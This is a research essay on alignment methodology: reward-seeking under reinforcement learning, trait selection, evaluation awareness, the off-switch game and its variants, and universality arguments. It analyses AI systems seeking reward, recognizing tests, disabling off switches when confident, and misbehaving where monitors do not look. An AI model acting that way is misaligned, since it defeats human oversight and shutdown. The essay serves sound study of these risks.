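In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the study on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This was one person's project during a course. Olmo may not seek reward, it may not have had enough reinforcement learning, or it may have learned the invented facts without using them. Højmark and colleagues had that last problem in their own early experiments, where models could repeat a planted belief when asked but often ignored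 it while coding. The method can find reward-seeking only in a model that can act on what it has read about its grader.

### A theory of which traits spread

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for quantifying the pressures that make traits more or less common during reinforcement learning, including traits that nobody chose to reward. The framework tracks how often traits occur without modelling the weights that produce them. The researchers tested it on several training pipelines and on models of different sizes. Arguments about why traits spread have so far been mostly qualitative, and the researchers want measurements to provide a common way to compare and test them.

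A team at Cambridge worked on the same question and arrived at an equation from evolutionary biology. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, give each answer a score s for some trait, such as flattery, and let ω be the factor by which one training step changes the answer's probability. If an answer's score doesn't depend on which version of the model wrote it, the average score T changes by

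ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

Here Cov is the covariance, which is positive when answers with a high score tend to become more likely. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and 60 per cent of the correct answers and 40 per cent of the wrong ones flatter the user. A training step raises the share of correct answers to 60 per cent, so ω is 1.2 for correct answers and 0.8 for wrong ones. The share of flattering answers rises from 50 to 52 per cent, although the grader checks only for correctness.

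Soubki and colleagues confirmed the equation in a toy model with 8,192 pairs of prompts and answers, where they could calculate everything exactly. They then trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included a hint from a user, and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time increasingly relied on the hints, until they followed almost every wrong hint in the test. The sum of the covariances closely matched the measured change.

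This agreement gives the theory only limited support, because the equation is an identity and has to hold for a model of any size, apart from sampling error. Researchers also need the model from after the training step to calculate ω. The equation can therefore show which change in probabilities made a trait spread, but it can't predict the trait's level a thousand steps ahead unless someone also knows how the covariance will change.

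#### Predictions from a simpler model

Making that sort of prediction requires assumptions about learning. *Physics of RL*, an earlier blog post, uses a toy model in which an AI can approach each task either by thinking about the grader or by using a trick specific to that environment. Each approach improves with practice, and practice in one environment helps somewhat in others. If thinking about the grader gives an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as the specific tricks, it becomes the dominant approach once there are enough environments. The rarer this kind of thinking is at the start, the more environments this takes, roughly following a power law.

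The post acknowledges several simplifying assumptions. It assumes that an attempt either seeks reward or doesn't, that getting better at a task in one of these ways doesn't help with the other, and that the benefits from different environments simply add up. It proposes testing these assumptions on small language models, where researchers can control the starting advantage and measure the transfer, because an existing large training run has too many unknowns.

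The post also makes the comparison with physics explicit, arguing that if alignment can become an exact science, it is because most details of training stop mattering and a few large-scale quantities remain. In its simulations, three different arrangements of environments gave power laws with similar slopes, which the post connects to universality. This pattern comes from one toy model, and whether real training runs share it is an empirical question. Højmark's results on o3 are consistent with the post's prediction that more varied training favours reward-seeking, but they hardly test it. The checkpoints come from a single run, so they also differ in amount of training and in ability.

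### Interpolation and extrapolation

If an effect appears in models with 0.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters from one family, it very likely appears at 14 billion too, since otherwise something would have to switch it off above 7 billion and back on before 32 billion. This argument doesn't extend to a model with a trillion parameters, because a single change anywhere between 32 billion and a trillion would be enough to break the pattern. Ghosh and colleagues saw such a break with learning rates, where the value that was best up to a certain width was clearly wrong beyond it.

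Size is also an imperfect measure of how far a finding has to transfer. A model can be smaller than one already tested and still have an ability the tested model lacked, perhaps because its developers used more reinforcement learning. Predicting its behaviour then requires extrapolation, even though its parameter count is within the tested range.

Reward-seeking most clearly depends on what a model understands, because a model needs some idea of what a grader is before it can try to please one. If ten models lack that idea, none of them will show reward-seeking, and their agreement is no evidence about an eleventh model that has it. Emergent misalignment seems to require less understanding, which may be why it appears in such small models. But the same tendency can lead to completely different harm in small and large models, since a half-billion-parameter model that gives bad medical advice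 can't carry out a plan to sabotage a research project.

More capable models can also undermine the measurement by recognizing that they are being tested. Højmark and colleagues give examples of models doing this in an evaluation of reward-seeking. In one, gpt-5.5 noticed that the grader's and the user's preferences differed and wrote the code the user would like. Partly for this reason, the researchers planted beliefs through training instead of just stating them in the prompt. A falling score in newer models could mean that they seek reward less or that they are better at spotting the test.

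Apollo Research has made evaluations of current models its second priority because they "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do" (*Apollo Update May 2026*, 2026). It now focuses on how trends such as growing situational awareness (a model's knowledge of its own circumstances) shape behaviour. That seems sensible, though trends can also break. One way to test how far to trust them is to predict the largest available model's result from smaller models' results and publish the prediction before running the experiment. For emergent misalignment, the prediction would have to include the rate, since few researchers would now be surprised that the effect exists.

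## Argument: what alignment toy models lack without a universality result

Some toy models in alignment research are mathematical games in which one or two idealized agents make a decision. Researchers use them to argue about how AI systems will behave or how developers should build them. Unlike a small network, such a game can't be repeated at a larger size, so it needs some other kind of support. The physicists' argument for the Ising model is a useful standard for that support. The off-switch game is a good test case because it is short enough to solve by hand and other researchers have since changed many of its assumptions.

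### The off-switch game

An AI with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it can't achieve the goal afterwards. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked when an AI would leave its off switch alone anyway. In their game, a robot is considering an action with some value U to a human. The robot wants U to be as high as possible but doesn't know it, while the human does. The robot has three options:

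- act at once and bypass the switch, which is worth U,
- switch itself off, which is worth 0,
- propose the action and wait, so that the human can either allow it (U) or switch the robot off (0).

Suppose the robot believes that U is +1 with probability 0.6 and −1 otherwise. Acting at once is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average. A perfect human allows the action only if it is good, so deferring is worth 0.6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that with such a human, deferring is never worse than the alternatives and is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. The human's choice gives the robot free information about U, which can't make a rational decision worse. They concluded that developers should make machines suitably uncertain about their objectives.

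Real people make mistakes, and if the human chooses wrongly with probability e, deferring is worth 0.6(1 − e) − 0.4e = 0.6 − e, which is less than 0.2 once e exceeds 0.4. This threshold is much lower for a more confident robot.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring | Deferring is better if e is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.60 − e | 0.40 |
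| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.95 − e | 0.05 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 − e | 0.01 |

In every case, the robot defers only to someone it expects to be wrong less often than itself.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues knew about this reversal. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger a big red off switch. They also derived a formula for the robot's gain from deferring when its belief about U is a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

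Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U, π′ is its slope, and C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large if the robot is uncertain and the human's choices depend strongly on U. The second is the value lost when the human overrules the robot at random.

The same game therefore describes both a robot that protects its off switch and one that disables it, and does not show which one a real system resembles. Progress in AI may move systems towards the second case. A human who errs 3 per cent of the time keeps control of a robot that is 95 per cent confident but loses control of one that is 99 per cent confident. The outcome depends on the robot's beliefs, so a robot that is overconfident or underrates the human will also bypass the switch. Making the robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants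 strengthens its incentive to defer, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that it also makes the robot less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from.

### Changing the game's other assumptions

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left errors in the robot's model of human preferences to future work. Carey (2017) showed in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that such an error can remove the robot's incentive to obey. In Carey's example, a safe action is worth 1 and a risky one is worth 2 or −50, with equal probability. Only the human knows which. There is a 10 per cent chance that the programmers made a sign error, in which case the robot thinks the risky action is worth 2 or 54. Both values are more than 1, so nothing the human could reveal would change the robot's choice, and it has no reason to listen even though it is still uncertain.

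The human loses 50 in 5 per cent of cases, which lowers the expected value by 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the expected value is negative whatever the human does. Adding an off switch doesn't help, because the faulty robot ignores it. If the programmers instead hard-code the robot to obey a shutdown order, the human can recommend the safe action and shut the robot down if it takes the risky path. The human then gets 1 in 90 per cent of cases and 0 in the rest, an average of 0.9.

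Even the hard-coded switch fails if the robot can avoid the situations in which the switch works. Carey considered giving the robot, on shutdown, a reward equal to what it would have expected from continuing. Whether the robot then accepts shutdown or avoids the switch depends on whether avoiding it would slightly lower or raise the robot's reward. The original theorem is still correct, but it assumes the robot's beliefs about human preferences are correct given the evidence, and a developer mostly wants an off switch for the cases where something has gone wrong.

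The game also assumes that the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. In its example, an AI has code for deleting files from a computer. Only the human knows whether the computer runs the old or the new operating system, and only the AI knows which one the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely.

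| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks first, the human's best policy is to allow the code only on the new system, which gives an average utility of 1. They do better if the AI runs old-system code without asking and asks only about new-system code, which raises the average to 7/4. The best joint plan therefore has the AI sometimes act without asking, even though the human is perfectly rational and shares its goal.

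Garber and colleagues also found cases in which giving the human more information, or the AI less, makes the AI defer less often, so a developer can't rely even on the direction of the effect. They cite a proof by Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave that the original results hold only if asking the human carries no penalty. With a perfect human and a robot that is 99 per cent confident, any penalty above 0.01 reverses the conclusion.

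Another approach is to prove a result for many environments at once. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) considers a broad class of decision problems in which an agent can shut itself down, tamper with its own reward or cause a catastrophe. It proves that no single reward function can make an agent meet all five standard conditions for corrigibility (accepting shutdown and correction) across this class. It proposes separate objectives in a strict order of priority, with safety ahead of the task. *The Oversight Game* (2025) notes that this design doesn't require the agent to be uncertain about human preferences.

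A theorem about a class is closer to a universality result in physics, because it covers members that nobody has examined. But the members here are formal decision problems, so a developer would still have to show that a trained language model behaves like an agent that maximizes a reward in one of them.

### Premise by premise

The physicists' argument needs a notion of scale, local interactions, a common fixed point, and few relevant perturbations. Using it in practice also requires a quantity to compare, a way to tell which universality class a system belongs to, and an estimate of the remaining error.

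| What the argument needs | Ising model and xenon | Off-switch game and an AI assistant |
|---|---|---|
| A quantity measured in both | The exponent β | The gain from deferring, which nobody can measure in the assistant |
| A notion of scale | Distance | None |
| A coarse-graining | Blocks of spins | None |
| Few relevant perturbations | Temperature and field | Unknown number |
| A test of class membership | Dimension, symmetry and range, checked against measured exponents | None |
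| A bound or estimate of the error | Corrections fade roughly as t^0.52 | None |

Researchers can't measure Δ by counting how often an assistant resists shutdown in a test, because that frequency depends on the assistant's confidence, its opinion of the user and whether it weighs outcomes the way the robot in the game does. Experiments on small networks are better in this respect, because researchers can measure the rate of misaligned answers in both a small model and a large one.

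Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that the human and the robot could stand for all of humanity and all AI systems. That is a claim about coarse-graining, since it replaces billions of agents with two, but they give no calculation to support it. We can construct one for a small part of the problem. Suppose three people vote on whether to switch the robot off, and each errs independently with probability e. The majority is wrong with probability

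e′ = 3e² − 2e³

If we then repeatedly replace each voter with a group of three, an error rate of 0.2 for one person falls to 0.104 for three people, 0.030 for nine and 0.003 for 27. A robot that is 95 per cent confident would bypass one such person but defer to nine. Human error is therefore an irrelevant perturbation under this coarse-graining as long as it starts below one half, and the perfect human of the original theorem is a fixed point.

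This kind of result would justify the toy model's simplification, but it holds only if the voters' errors are independent. If the robot's report misleads all of them at once 6 per cent of the time, the committee's error rate never drops below 6 per cent, and the robot that is 95 per cent confident bypasses a committee of any size. We can't learn from the game how often a real AI would mislead real people all at once.

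Alignment toy models also lack a calculation, like the one for the Ising fixed point, that would complete the list of perturbations that matter. Researchers have changed one assumption at a time, as physicists did when they compared lattices in the 1960s, and found that human error, a wrong reward model, private information and a penalty for asking can each reverse the conclusion.

### Rare and worst cases

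Even a universality result might not cover the behaviour that safety researchers worry about most. Physicists usually apply universality to typical large-scale behaviour, while a safety failure may be very rare. In the central limit theorem, for example, sums that share a Gaussian limit near the centre can have very different tails. For 100 tosses of a fair coin, the Gaussian approximation gives the probability of exactly 50 heads to within about 0.1 per cent, but its estimate for 100 heads is more than 20 million times too high.

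Universality can extend to rare events, as in the simulations of the two-dimensional Ising class, but matching exponents don't imply that it does.

Testing can't easily fill the gap. If an assistant does something dangerous once in a million conversations, there is a 99 per cent chance that 10,000 test conversations will include no failures, while a billion real ones would include about a thousand. An attacker who searches for the right prompt can make failures far more common. *Quick Paper Review* says that theories of training are meant to predict average behaviour from aggregate statistics, not to solve this problem. It sees no hope that they will reveal the algorithm inside a particular network or provide a rigorous way to audit it.

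### Details that training selects for

Xenon's atoms stay the same no matter how physicists model them, but training changes a network in whatever way raises its score, and those changes can affect details that a toy model left out because they seemed negligible. Suppose a behaviour starts with odds of one in a million and each training step multiplies those odds by 1.01. It reaches even odds after about 1,400 steps, so a toy model that omitted the behaviour because it was rare would miss this growth.

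Oversight can create this sort of selection. If a monitor reads only part of a model's activity, and training penalizes whatever the monitor catches, training favours misbehaviour in the part that the monitor doesn't read. A toy model in which the monitor sees everything would give the wrong answer for the systems that developers had trained against the monitor. Toy models of training can still be useful, because they can include the selection pressure. The covariance equation for traits in reinforcement learning includes it, but only for traits that someone has thought to score.

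### A bound without universality

Greenspan and colleagues accept much of this criticism. Their more modest research programme, scale-aware interpretability, would borrow renormalization's methods for separating important features from unimportant ones, without assuming that neural networks fall into universality classes. They don't expect networks in general to show universality or critical behaviour, and see no fundamental reason why the space of networks should contain the fixed points this would require.

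They want a separation of scales with a known error instead. A researcher would start with a network's features, a scale on which to order them, a quantity to preserve (such as a measure of deception) and a tolerance ε. The method would return a smaller set of features and a guarantee that changes in the discarded ones can't alter the chosen quantity by more than ε.

Many small contributions can add up. Suppose a researcher discards 10,000 features, each of which can shift a safety score by 0.001 in either direction. The total shift is typically about 0.1 if their signs are random, but 10 if they all point the same way. A worst-case guarantee has to rule out the larger shift, which training or an attacker might produce. Greenspan and colleagues regard a probabilistic bound as achievable and a strict bound on every discarded component as the ideal. They also warn of features that are dangerously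 irrelevant, like the coupling u above four dimensions.

The programme doesn't yet have a scale along which to coarse-grain. For diffusion models, Greenspan and colleagues suggest the noise level, because adding noise erases fine detail before coarse structure. For language models they list several candidates, including context length and the modes of a kernel. They exclude width and learning rate because they think these select a regime rather than provide a direction for coarse-graining. As first steps, they propose a toy model of renormalization, probably trained on artificial data with a known hierarchy, and a general tool that would extract features at many scales, whereas sparse autoencoders attempt this at one.

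If this worked, it would give someone defending a toy model much of what a universality class provides. Two networks with the same coarse description, and small enough bounds on everything else, would have to behave alike in the chosen respect. Researchers would have to establish this separately for each pair of networks and each quantity. So far it is a plan, and Greenspan and colleagues acknowledge that guarantees that hold in idealized cases may weaken in real systems.

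### Whether networks are homogeneous enough

A magnet is made of many nearly identical parts, so averaging over a block loses little information. A commenter on *Renormalization Redux*, a forum post that recommends field theory for interpreting networks, asked whether the approach assumes that trained networks are similarly homogeneous. The commenter imagined having chemical measurements from every small region of a tiger, and asked whether methods from statistical physics, which might describe the tiger's overall thermodynamics, could also distinguish its tissues or predict what it will do.

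The reply was that physicists can also handle non-uniform materials, such as semiconductors with impurities. They first find a theory of the regular crystal. To describe the region near an impurity, they then treat the closest few impurities individually and average over the distant ones as noise. The hope is to describe a network's behaviour similarly, as a few specific circuits on top of an averaged background.

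This is a reasonable answer for a network in which a few circuits account for most of the computation on any given input. But a semiconductor has a regular crystal structure, which physicists knew before they added the impurities. A trained network may have no such background, or one that explains little of what the network does. The post's starting point, a network much wider than it is deep, is close to Gaussian, and its defenders agree that real AI systems are not in that regime.

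Another commenter objected that you can't tell which details matter from the network alone. For example, if a model wanders off topic and then returns, the detour changes many token predictions but may make no difference to the user. Physicists also choose which quantity to study, such as magnetization, but they can then calculate which couplings affect it. For an AI system, the important quantity is often its effect on the world, which is hard to define and harder to calculate from the weights.

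### The natural abstraction hypothesis

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, has proposed that universality comes from the world that AI systems learn about rather than from the networks. *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* divides the hypothesis into three claims and suggests a test for each.

| Claim | Proposed test |
|---|---|
| A short summary of most physical systems contains everything relevant far away | Simulate a realistic system and measure how much information reaches distant parts |
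| These summaries are the concepts people use | Check whether the summaries from such a simulation are recognizable |
| Many kinds of mind learn the same summaries | Train different systems in a world with known abstractions and look for them inside |

The standard example is a gas in a box. Collisions quickly amplify any uncertainty about the molecules, until only conserved quantities such as the total energy are useful for prediction. According to *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), this holds for any observer, human or not, because it is a property of the gas. As in coarse-graining, most details disappear with distance or time and a few survive.

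Wentworth and Lorell (2025) formalized part of this in *Natural Latents*. They consider two agents that make the same predictions about an environment but explain them with different hidden variables, and ask when one agent's variables can be expressed in terms of the other's. A natural latent is a variable that can be recovered from different parts of a system separately. Once it is known, the parts are independent of one another. The bias of a coin is an approximate example, because the tosses are independent given the bias, and the bias can be estimated to within about 0.016 from either half of 2,000 tosses. They proved that an agent's natural latents can always be expressed in terms of the other agent's variables, and that no weaker conditions guarantee this without further assumptions.

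The theorem assumes that the agents already agree in their predictions, which a toy model and its target usually don't. It also doesn't establish which natural latents a system will learn. Adragna, who has studied the hypothesis on a research fellowship, notes that any dataset seems to contain an enormous number of them. In a collection of 20 dogs, the features shared by all the dogs may form a natural latent, but so may the features shared by any of the collection's more than one million subsets.

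What a network learns also depends on how it is trained. A commenter on the 2025 update argues that networks learn in small local steps, so they can acquire a complicated solution only if its pieces are useful separately. A concept could be the best summary and still be practically impossible for a network to learn. *Disentangling Abstraction from Statistical Pattern Matching in Human and Machine Learning* (2022) trained networks on boards generated by abstract rules. For some rules, the networks did as well or better on boards that matched only the statistics of the rule-generated boards, which suggests that they had learned the statistics and not the rule.

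Critics doubt the natural abstraction hypothesis most for the concepts that alignment needs. In the comments on *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, one reader separated the claim that useful abstractions exist from the stronger claim that they are unique. Another expected "justice" to depend on human instincts and history in a way that "tree" does not. Wentworth replied that people without snow will have no concept of snow, but that natural abstractions are discrete, so two minds that have the concept can't have slightly different versions of it. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (Bosch, Sommers and colleagues, 2026) disputes the broader idea that all sufficiently capable systems converge on universal representations.

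The evidence is still thin. Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023), in *Natural Abstractions*, wrote out formal proofs of several of the programme's results but criticized its progress and its relevance to alignment. The 2025 update calls natural latents arguably the only rigorous foothold so far. Toy models are usually meant to capture the laws that relate high-level variables, and the update lists those laws as an open problem.

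Shared concepts would also leave the off-switch problem unsolved. The robot in the game understands what the switch is and what the human wants it for, but it still disables the switch when it is 95 per cent confident and the human errs 10 per cent of the time.

### Toy models that only show possibility

These gaps don't matter if a toy model is meant only to refute a general claim. Some people had argued that an AI pursuing a goal will always have a reason to disable its off switch. The off-switch game is a counterexample, even if no real system resembles it. Garber's file-deletion game is a counterexample to the claim that an AI will always defer to a rational human who shares its goal.

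Hadfield-Menell and colleagues went further by recommending uncertainty as a design principle and saying they expected their qualitative results to generalize. That recommendation is about systems outside the game, so it needs evidence that the details the game omits don't reverse the result, but several of them do. A warning needs such evidence too if it is about how likely a failure is. The file-deletion game gives developers a good reason to test assistants that know things their users don't, but no estimate of how often those assistants will act without asking.
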